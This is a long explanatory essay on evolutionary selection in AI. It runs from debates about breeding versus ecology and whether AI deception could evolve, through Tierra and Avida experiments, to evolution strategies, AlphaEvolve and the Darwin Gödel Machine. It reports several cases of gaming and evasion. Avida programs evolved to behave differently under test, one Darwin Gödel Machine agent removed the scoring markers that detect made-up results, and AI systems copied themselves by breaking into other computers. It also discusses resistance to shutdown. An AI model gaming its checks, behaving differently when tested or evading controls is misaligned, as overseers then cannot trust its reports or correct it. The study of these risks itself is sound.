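A separate disagreement is about who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can download and alter a model whose developer has published its parameters, so hobbyists and competitors also influence which versions spread. To Müller and colleagues this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for obedience, but social media platforms may then select for content that keeps people scrolling, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

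Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without any central plan, and their differing wishes produced varied dog breeds. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. An AI system bred to be addictive could do harm, as cigarettes have, but the harm would come from human greed rather than blind evolution.

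Boudry is right that many human choices do not amount to blind selection. Yet breeders can produce a trait without intending to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection". If users with otherwise different tastes all prefer agents that please them, flattery can spread even though nobody asked for it. An addictive system also affects its users in much the same way whether it comes from greed or from evolution.

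In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging complex systems only by their behaviour carries some risk, but points out that breeders did this for millennia without knowing about genes. They sometimes had accidents, such as when potato breeders reactivated a dormant gene that made the plants poisonous.

The comparison understates the problem for software, because a program can be copied widely. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If a million copies each carry out a thousand tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means a thousand failures a day. Unlike a potato, an agent can also behave differently during testing.

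### Is deception in language models evolved?

Müller and colleagues say that language models already show "deceptive competence", which makes it hard for people to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception. Language models learn from text written by people, who sometimes lie and threaten, so they produce lies and threats where a story seems to call for them, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance.

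Boudry argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. The genes for a moth's wing pattern spread because the pattern fools birds, even though the moth does not know this. A language model in use gains nothing comparable, since fooling a user does not affect how many copies of it are made. When developers find deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model, so deception should become rarer. He cites a blog post reporting that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions.

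In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that the effects of deception matter more than its origin. Whether it comes from evolution or training, deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variations. This is a sensible answer about danger, but it treats deception as one of the things that let uncontrolled selection begin, rather than as a product of selection.

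Boudry and Friederich set a stricter test, under which a scenario is truly Darwinian only if deceptive systems become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against them. They know of no good reason to expect this, and they point out that an agent would hide selfish aims only if it already had some.

The outcome depends on whether undetected cheating helps variants to reproduce. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 variants are honest, 90 cheat in ways that a test detects and 10 cheat in ways that it misses. When the developer discards the 90, the share of cheats falls from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, but the test cannot catch any of those that remain. Their share stays at 1.1 per cent if cheating brings no advantage, but if it raises their benchmark scores and so gives them 5 per cent more copies per generation than honest variants, they outnumber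 the honest variants after 93 generations.

Selection of this kind has produced disguises before, with no selfish aim at the start. Farmers who weeded rice by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they recognised, and over centuries the surviving grass came to look like rice. The farmers did not control how the grass reproduced, but developers can go back to an earlier model or change the test.

### How much caution does this justify?

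Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Because expert opinion on AI includes the possible collapse of human society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

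Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm of going without a technology. By his account, excessive fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. He is more open to a narrower rule, proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

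Preparing for the worst outcome that any expert foresees lets the most alarmed expert set the policy, however weak the evidence. The Rio wording requires less because it covers only cost-effective measures. A ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, which Boudry supports, would probably meet that condition, since few people would lose anything by it. The principle gives less guidance on laboratory research into self-improving AI, where people could lose a great deal from a ban.

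### People and AI as one unit of selection

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks that people and AI could merge into a single unit of selection, meaning something that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. He does not expect AI to become like a domestic animal or a rival. Such mergers have happened before. For example, the cells of all plants and animals descend from a partnership between two microbes that once lived separately. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing dependence between people and AI could lead to something similar. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes this idea as still speculative.

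An experiment with bacteria shows that selection on whole communities can outweigh the advantage of one partner. Rainey reports that his laboratory put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Equal numbers of the two made a well look yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 yellowest communities and used each to start two new ones. Yellow communities still survived after 35 rounds. When the researchers instead chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every well.

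Rainey imagines a law that gives every child an AI device containing a copy of what the parents' devices have learned. Each person and device would then form a pair that inherits from earlier pairs. Selection would favour pairs that did well together, and the partners would grow more dependent on each other. He worries that a government or a religious group could use such a system to steer people's behaviour.

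*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes other routes. AI systems that reproduced by themselves could form partnerships with people, much as different species do. Companies might also become able to reproduce. If a company's knowledge and routines were stored in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and create a similar company. Competition would then favour companies that reproduced reliably, and probably workers who complied with the AI.

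People would not necessarily be in charge of such a partnership. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from one of the two original microbes. They have lost most of their genes, and the cell nucleus now controls them. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate.

Fast software would do little to speed up the inherited-device route. A person and their AI reproduce as a pair only when the person has children, so ten generations would take 200 to 300 years, although the AI could change a lot between generations. The inheritance is also weak at present, because people replace their devices every few years and get most of their software from companies, not from their parents. In the experiment, the researchers imposed the rules of reproduction from outside, and Rainey's law would have to do the same for people. The version of the idea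 in which companies reproduce is easier to imagine, because they could do so much faster and without a new law.

### Where the sides agree

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all accept that uncontrolled copying with inheritance would be dangerous, because it would favour systems that resist shutdown and evade controls. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release such systems at some point, by accident or on purpose.

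Boudry does not expect a catastrophe to follow. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but AI systems would be under the same restraint only while they needed people to supply power and repair machines. Competitors are under no such restraint, and Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that escaped AI systems would also have to compete with well-behaved ones. A reader commented on the essay that feral dogs keep much of the temperament that people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI systems might stay fairly docile for a while.

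The sides also disagree about how close such a release is. Müller and colleagues ask whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have bred AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that stricter regulation could have closed off known routes to a pandemic. Read that way, the comparison supports regulation but isn't evidence that a release is close. Müller and colleagues also point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, but Boudry notes that people still set the tests that determine which versions survive.

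Rana and Singh's stronger evidence is that AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They say this copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible, though it did not itself result from evolution. But computers copy data almost perfectly, so the variation that selection needs would have to come from elsewhere, for example agents that rewrite their own instructions and pass the changes on. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is.

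## Experiments with evolving programs in closed software worlds

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a software world in which programs copy themselves and form lineages. Tierra and its successor Avida come close to directly testing what selection does to self-copying programs. Both are closed worlds whose programs cannot spread to other machines, because they run on a simulated computer in a machine language that no real processor can run.

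### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gives safety as the most urgent reason for simulating the computer. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, and their changing code would make them hard to eradicate. Ray's practical reason was that almost any random change breaks an ordinary program, a problem that had also worried Farmer and Belin. He therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which a mutated program is more likely to still work. To jump to another part of its code, a Tierran program gives a short pattern instead of the exact address most programs use, and the simulated computer looks for the nearest matching pattern.

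A run starts with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000. The program can only copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of free memory of the same length, copies its instructions there one at a time and starts the copy running. The simulated computer gives each program repeated short turns on the processor. It is also designed to introduce copying errors, altering about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the computer starts deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that have produced the most errors.

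Tierra's original program takes about 840 steps to copy itself, and about 375 copies fill the memory. Ray's laptop ran 12 million steps an hour, so a generation took about a minute and a half. Larger computers were about five times faster. Lehman and colleagues report that complex communities appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, although Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened.

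Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, which took the laptop less than an hour. One kind arose from a single mutation. The original program marks its end with one pattern and its copying routine with a slightly different one. When a changed bit made the two patterns identical, the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting one another. Any program can read and run another's code, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites were short and copied faster than their hosts, but they stopped reproducing wherever hosts became scarce. When Ray switched mutation off, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

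Ray describes the later arrivals in this order, although not every run produced all of them:

| Length (instructions) | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 79 | Resisted the 45-instruction parasites |
| 51 | Lived as a parasite on the resistant programs |
| 80 | Captured the processor time of parasites |
| 61 | Reproduced only when next to similar programs |
| 27 | Sat between these cooperating programs and captured their processor time |

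The 80-instruction program in the table differed from the original in 19 instructions. It let a parasite use its copying routine once, then replaced the parasite's record of its position and length with the host's. From then on the parasite copied the host. This wiped out the parasites and left a population of close relatives, in which cooperation could spread.

Selection also made programs more efficient. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, Ray (1994) reports that in conditions favouring short programs, those that could reproduce on their own shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, in more than 1,500 generations. The shortest copied itself in 146 steps instead of 839. Other lineages became more intricate, copying two or three instructions on each pass through the copying loop, which saved steps but required more code.

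Tierra shows that parasitism and cheating can arise quickly without anyone designing them. This supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that selfish replication leads to such behaviour even in very simple systems, but Tierra made it easy by letting programs run one another's code. Without that rule, the 45-instruction mutant would have left no offspring. The parasites were also fairly harmless, since they took only space from their hosts. In one test, Ray put host programs of 20 different lengths together without mutation, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million steps. With a parasite added, 15 remained after 35 million steps.

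### Avida and the evolution of a complex ability

The physicist Christoph Adami and students at the California Institute of Technology began Avida in the 1990s, after Adami came across Tierra. Adami told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that the most important difference between the two systems is that Avida can reward programs for carrying out computations.

A typical Avida world is a grid with room for 3,600 programs, each with its own simulated processor. A program copies itself with occasional errors, and the copy replaces whatever was in a nearby cell. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore take over. A program that performs a rewarded operation on numbers from its surroundings receives extra processor time and so copies itself faster. Avida combines features of the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because people set the rewards but the programs do their own copying.

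Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution produces an ability that depends on many parts. They chose the operation EQU ("equals"), in which a program reads two strings of 32 bits and writes a third, with a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The program gets no reward if any bit is wrong. The programs' only built-in logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU needs at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

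Programs also earned rewards for eight simpler operations, including NOT, AND and OR. The two easiest doubled a program's processor time, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. At first, about one copy in five contained a mutation.

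The researchers ran 50 populations for 15,873 generations each, counted at the speed of the original program. Nelson and Sanford (2011) write in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* that a generation in Avida takes only a few seconds, so a run of this length would take roughly half a day. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

Lenski and colleagues then withdrew the rewards for one or two of the simpler operations at a time, trying all 36 possible choices with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent under full rewards, and the difference could be due to chance. No single simpler operation was essential. But when they rewarded EQU alone, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these tested more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

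Because Avida can record every ancestor, the researchers could trace how EQU evolved. In the population they examined most closely, it appeared after 111 steps in which an offspring differed from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Simpler operations already depended on 22 of those 35. Eighteen of the 111 steps had reduced fitness. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost EQU.

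As in the earlier example of an agent that needs 40 correct settings, evolution succeeded only where partial versions were useful, and in Avida people had made them useful. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck", and they answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a fair defence of the experiment as biology, but it doesn't settle whether the route to a dangerous ability in evolved AI would contain useful steps that nobody had arranged. Even with the steps arranged in Avida, more than half of the populations failed to evolve an operation that a programmer can write in 19 instructions.

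### Conflict in place of graded rewards

Other evolving programs may provide useful steps. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* by removing Avida's graded rewards and adding parasites. A host could get the resources it needed by performing any of the nine operations, and harder operations brought no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host if they had at least one operation in common, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. At the start, hosts and parasites could perform only NOT.

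The experiment lasted about 7,900 host generations and 21,700 parasite generations, counted at the speed of the original programs. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

This was more than a simple arms race, because a hard operation protected a host no better than an easy one. Performing EQU or NAND protected a host only from parasites that did not perform the same operation. Hosts and parasites could have switched back and forth between NOT and NAND forever. But the parasites came to perform several operations each, often four or five, including some that most hosts had abandoned. To escape, a host had to perform an operation that few parasites performed, and those operations were usually harder.

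Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing the parasites from responding to new hosts. In one version they kept the mixture of parasites fixed, and in another they replayed the changes from an earlier run. In both versions the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them. They also matched single hosts against single parasites for 50 rounds, with no surrounding population. These hosts became no more complex than hosts that had never met a parasite.

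Parasites also made it easier for hosts to adapt. Mutations that switched a host from one operation to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. In effect, these hosts had become better at escaping parasites, which is relevant to the warning that imperfect attempts to control self-copying AI would select for evasion.

However, complexity stopped rising. Populations that started with NOT ended at about the same average complexity as those that started with EQU. Conflict had replaced the graded rewards, but the researchers had still chosen the nine operations, and the world contained nothing harder than EQU.

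### Surprises from other experiments

Tierra and Avida both appear in the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which sorts its 32 accounts into four categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.
- **Unintended debugging:** the evolved designs exploited a fault in the software or hardware.
- **Exceeded expectations:** evolution produced a valid solution that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible.
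- **Convergence with biology:** the results resembled something in nature, as Tierra's parasites did.

The best-known case of a misspecified fitness function comes from *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), in which the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. Bodies and networks evolved together, in populations of several hundred, according to the notes to Sims's video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. For movement on land, the score was a creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the first attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that covered ground quickly by falling over, without any muscles. Some added a somersault to get further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began, and later runs produced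 walking and swimming. The work needed a supercomputer at the time, but *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes how several researchers later reproduced it on standard PCs.

In an experiment with Avida, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs withstand harmful mutations while preventing them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

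Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main world. Programs then evolved that performed the speed-raising operations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria solved the problem only by tracking reproduction in the main world and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors. The programs had no intentions and did not know they were being tested. Deleting those that failed was enough to select for behaviour that differed between test and use, much like that of the undetected cheats in the argument about deceptive AI.

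In the third case, Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The task looked hard, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and gave a perfect score to software that would have torn a real aircraft apart. Sims had already expected this kind of trouble, writing in a remark quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bugs in a simulation, a serious problem for anyone who wants to move a simulated design to a physical robot.

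Lehman and colleagues asked researchers only for surprising stories, so their collection cannot show how often such things happen. The 90 submissions would represent 9 per cent of experiments if those researchers had run 1,000 between them, but less than 0.1 per cent if they had run 100,000.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers can report only the surprises they notice. Lehman and colleagues point out that published papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and omit the earlier failures. They think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise, and suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are. The cases are good evidence of how evolved designs go wrong and a reason to watch what a design does instead of relying on its score, but they can't be used to estimate the risk in any particular project.

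### Why novelty levels off

Tierra produced its first parasites within an hour, but longer runs were less eventful. Ray's longest run lasted 2.86 billion steps, about two days on the larger computers, under conditions that favoured neither long nor short programs. In runs of this kind, most programs stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over and also stayed dominant for long periods. However, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) reports that the programs' measured complexity did not increase in a size-neutral run.

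Artificial life researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new forms. In the late 1990s some of them devised a statistical test for it, based on how long each component of an evolving system persists and whether successful new ones keep accumulating. The fossil record passed, but the first artificial worlds they examined did not. A later world called Geb passed. But a world can pass by continuing to produce successful new components, without any individual becoming more capable in general.

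The simplest explanation for the levelling-off is that the programs run out of rewards to gain. Nelson and Sanford found that fitness in Avida approached a maximum as the nine rewarded operations spread. Adding a tenth reward would only delay the levelling-off, and people would have to keep devising new rewards for fitness to keep rising.

*Creativity in Evolution* says that such worlds have a more basic design fault, because their builders concentrated on the individual programs, especially on how they reproduce, and gave little thought to how the environment should work or how individuals should affect one another. Similarly, Paul Rainey said in O'Neill's article that Avida captured none of the ecological complexity that shapes selection among living bacteria. Adami agreed that Avida's worlds were "extraordinarily simple", and said that the group was adding different resources that populations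 could adapt to separately.

The host-parasite results support this explanation, because interaction between programs raised complexity. But a simple environment cannot be the whole explanation. Lenski told O'Neill that *E. coli* bacteria were still undergoing major changes after more than 30,000 generations in constant laboratory conditions. Bacteria have thousands of genes and can draw on all of chemistry, so their composition may matter as much as their environment.

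*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* considers two further causes. Without pressure to stay short, programs fill up with useless code. Tierra also takes its mutations from a formula that only imitates randomness. Because a formula cannot create information, the paper argues that the complexity of the whole system, and of each program in it, has a fixed limit. It proposes replacing the formula with a source of true randomness. The argument about individual programs is doubtful, because a very short program can list every number with a million digits, and most of those numbers are far more complex than the program.

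Selection can also eliminate the source of new variation. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage benefits in the short run from having fewer of them. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which the mutation rate could evolve. It fell to zero, which protected the existing programs but ended further improvement.

### Narrow skills

Evolved programs have also performed poorly outside the conditions in which they evolved. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes Avida programs that could move and sense the cell beneath them. Each program had its own grid with a winding path of food. Some cells signalled a left or right turn, and programs lost energy when they stepped off the path. Nothing marked the end of the path, so the researchers assumed that even the best program would take one wrong step there.

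After about 11,200 generations, one of 50 populations did better. On paths that turned right, its programs counted their steps and turned back at the end without stepping off. Nobody had rewarded counting, and Lehman and colleagues list the case among those that exceeded expectations. But Grabowski and colleagues call the strategy "brittle". Evolution had used only four paths, and the ability was specific to them. On an unfamiliar path that turned left, the program went the wrong way at the first corner and never reproduced. On a longer path that turned right, it reached the end but did not reproduce either.

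According to O'Neill, Microsoft expected programs to grow so large within 20 to 50 years that their errors would make them unusable, and it became interested in Adami's work as a way to evolve software instead of having programmers write all of it. Adami's group spent a year studying which features make a programming language easier to evolve. Microsoft then turned to more applied research, while Adami wanted to continue with basic questions.

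These experiments give little support to the idea that fast generations alone lead to general ability. They are weaker evidence about evolution that starts with capable systems, because Tierra and Avida began with programs of 50 to 100 instructions that could do little or nothing except copy themselves, and every change came from random errors. A language model, by contrast, can already write working code before selection begins.

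## Experiments that evolve neural networks and language-model agents

Researchers who apply evolution to language models start with models already trained on a large share of what people have written. In some experiments, evolution changes the model's parameters. In others, the parameters stay fixed and evolution changes the programs the model writes, including the code that makes it an agent by giving it tools and instructions.

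### Evolution strategies

The main method for evolving parameters is evolution strategies, which use the scores of bad variants as well as good ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, describe a standard version for language models. Each generation has four steps:

1. The computer makes N variants of the network. For variant i, it draws one random number per parameter (together called εᵢ), multiplies them by a small constant and adds the results to the parameters.
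2. Every variant attempts the same tasks and receives a score.
3. The computer subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, rᵢ, is positive for variants that beat the average and negative for the others.
4. It updates the original network and discards the variants.

The update is

new parameters = old parameters + (α ÷ N) × (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_Nε_N)

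where α sets the size of the step. Take a single parameter that starts at 0.50. Four variants change it using the random numbers 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and they score 12, 8, 11 and 9. The rescaled scores are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63, and the average of the four products is 0.79. If α is 0.05, the parameter rises to about 0.54.

In a real network, each variant's score reflects changes to millions or billions of parameters at once, so it gives very little information about any one of them. Averaging over more variants reduces the noise, but ordinary evolution strategies need a full set of random numbers and a separate, slow calculation for each variant.

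EGGROLL, the system with which Sarkar and colleagues reached populations of 1,048,576, needs much less computation for each variant. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each input and one for each output, 8,192 in total, and multiplies each input number by each output number to get a "low-rank" grid of 16.8 million changes. The processor can then do the main calculation for all variants together and add a small correction for each. The average of many low-rank changes can still move the network's parameters in any direction. With large populations of models with billions of parameters, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

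That comparison is with older evolutionary methods. The best-known comparison with gradient training comes from a small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch by evolution. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, while a gradient-trained network with the same number and width of layers reached 3.58. This measure is the average number of bits needed to record each character using the model's predictions, so lower is better. But the largest evolutionary run used about 180 times as many processor-hours, and the gradient-trained network used the plainest form of gradient descent. Both scores are poor, since large language models need less than one bit per byte on ordinary English text.

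Evolution strategies have been more competitive at improving models already trained with gradients. With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a number puzzle to 35 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO, a widely used gradient method for learning from rewards. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 30 per cent after 12 hours on 32 processors.

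Wang and colleagues trained an agent that solves mathematics problems by searching an encyclopedia and running code. Standard evolution strategies matched GRPO but needed an estimated 481 processor-hours, compared with 79 for GRPO. They used less memory, running on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes, while the smallest setup on which GRPO worked had eight cards with 48 gigabytes each. Confining each random change to a randomly chosen quarter of the parameters achieved 92 per cent of GRPO's improvement with slightly less computing than GRPO used. One person with a good gaming card can therefore breed such an agent, which makes breeding harder to control centrally.

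Each generation in this experiment tested 40 variants on 64 problems and took about 4.3 processor-hours, or half an hour on eight processors. A generation of software evolution takes a fraction of a second only when the test is short, and tests of capable agents tend to be long.

Evolution strategies can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the number puzzle and kept testing an older skill, choosing a sensible ending for a short description. With evolution strategies, the puzzle score levelled off after about 200 generations, but the score on the older skill kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. With GRPO, the score on the older skill stayed stable. After 500 generations, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000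 times as far as GRPO had.

The population of 30 probably explains much of this. Thirty scores are too few to find a good direction for 1.5 billion parameters, so most of each update is noise that changes nearly all of them. GRPO, by contrast, left about 95 per cent of the parameters almost unchanged. Larger populations reduce the noise, so models trained with EGGROLL may forget less, but Abdi and colleagues tested a different evolution strategy and measured only one older skill. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes from earlier training and might weaken in the same way.

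### Language models that propose the changes

Random changes would break most ordinary programs, but a language model can read a program and suggest a sensible change. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses this method to improve algorithms.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The system then picks some of the better programs found so far, shows them to a language model and asks for a modified version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the evaluator scores the new programs, and only the top-ranked correct ones join the database. The database also keeps programs that differ in, for example, length, so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025)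 compares the model's role to mutation and the evaluator's to a fitness function. New programs inherit text from earlier ones, while the language model does not change.

Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In mathematics, the system found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch one central sphere in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists uses in circuit design and in the code that runs AI models. Google DeepMind tested the effect of removing parts of the system, including the evolutionary loop, and each removal worsened the results on two problems.

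According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, so the method no longer depends on Google. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

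The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that write code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The process begins with one agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, a separate model reads a record of the agent's failures and proposes one improvement. The agent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins an archive. The most promising copies attempt another 140. An agent's descendants inherit its instructions, tools and working methods, and all use the same underlying model.

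Any agent in the archive that has not reached a perfect score can become a parent, with a chance proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

If two agents have the same number of offspring, one that solves 50 per cent of tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 per cent. Once an agent has nine working offspring, its chance of being chosen falls to a tenth of what it was with none. The rule therefore favours agents that solve more tasks, but it also keeps choosing those with few offspring.

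After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, or about four hours per new agent. About half of the new agents could still edit code, far more than random mutation would have left working.

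Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed (the Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks):

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

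Agents made almost no progress when there was no choice among parents. On SWE-bench, however, the original agent could write all the changes needed for 19 of the 30 percentage points of improvement, so that part of the gain did not require agents to become better at improving agents. Chance may explain part of the differences between versions, since Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The full system also cost more than twice as much to run as either of the first two reduced versions.

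The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored worse than their parents, as in the evolution of EQU in Avida. The improvements were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Some carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. But an agent evolved on Polyglot with another model raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. Models released since then have scored above 50 per cent on SWE-bench with very simple agent code, so better models have made much of the evolved code unnecessary.

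The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour. However, a fitness function failed in a side experiment that rewarded agents for no longer making up the results of tools they had not used. Sakana AI, a company that helped to develop the system, reported that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

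The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Some successors change how the search works or let agents edit more of it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes furthest in letting agents edit the search, because its agents can edit the procedure that modifies them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across different kinds of task.

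### How much selection contributes

A language model could solve some of these problems without evolution if prompted enough times. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's collection. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, which ShinkaEvolve used for 500 to 800 generations. The first simpler method generated many separate programs with a model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and prompted it for new ones. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems.

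Neither method used scores to choose parents. They only selected the best program at the end, and picking one program out of 1,000 supplies at most ten bits of information. Nearly everything else in the winning program came from the model and the prompt. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and some problems seem to need a longer search. On the sphere problem, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

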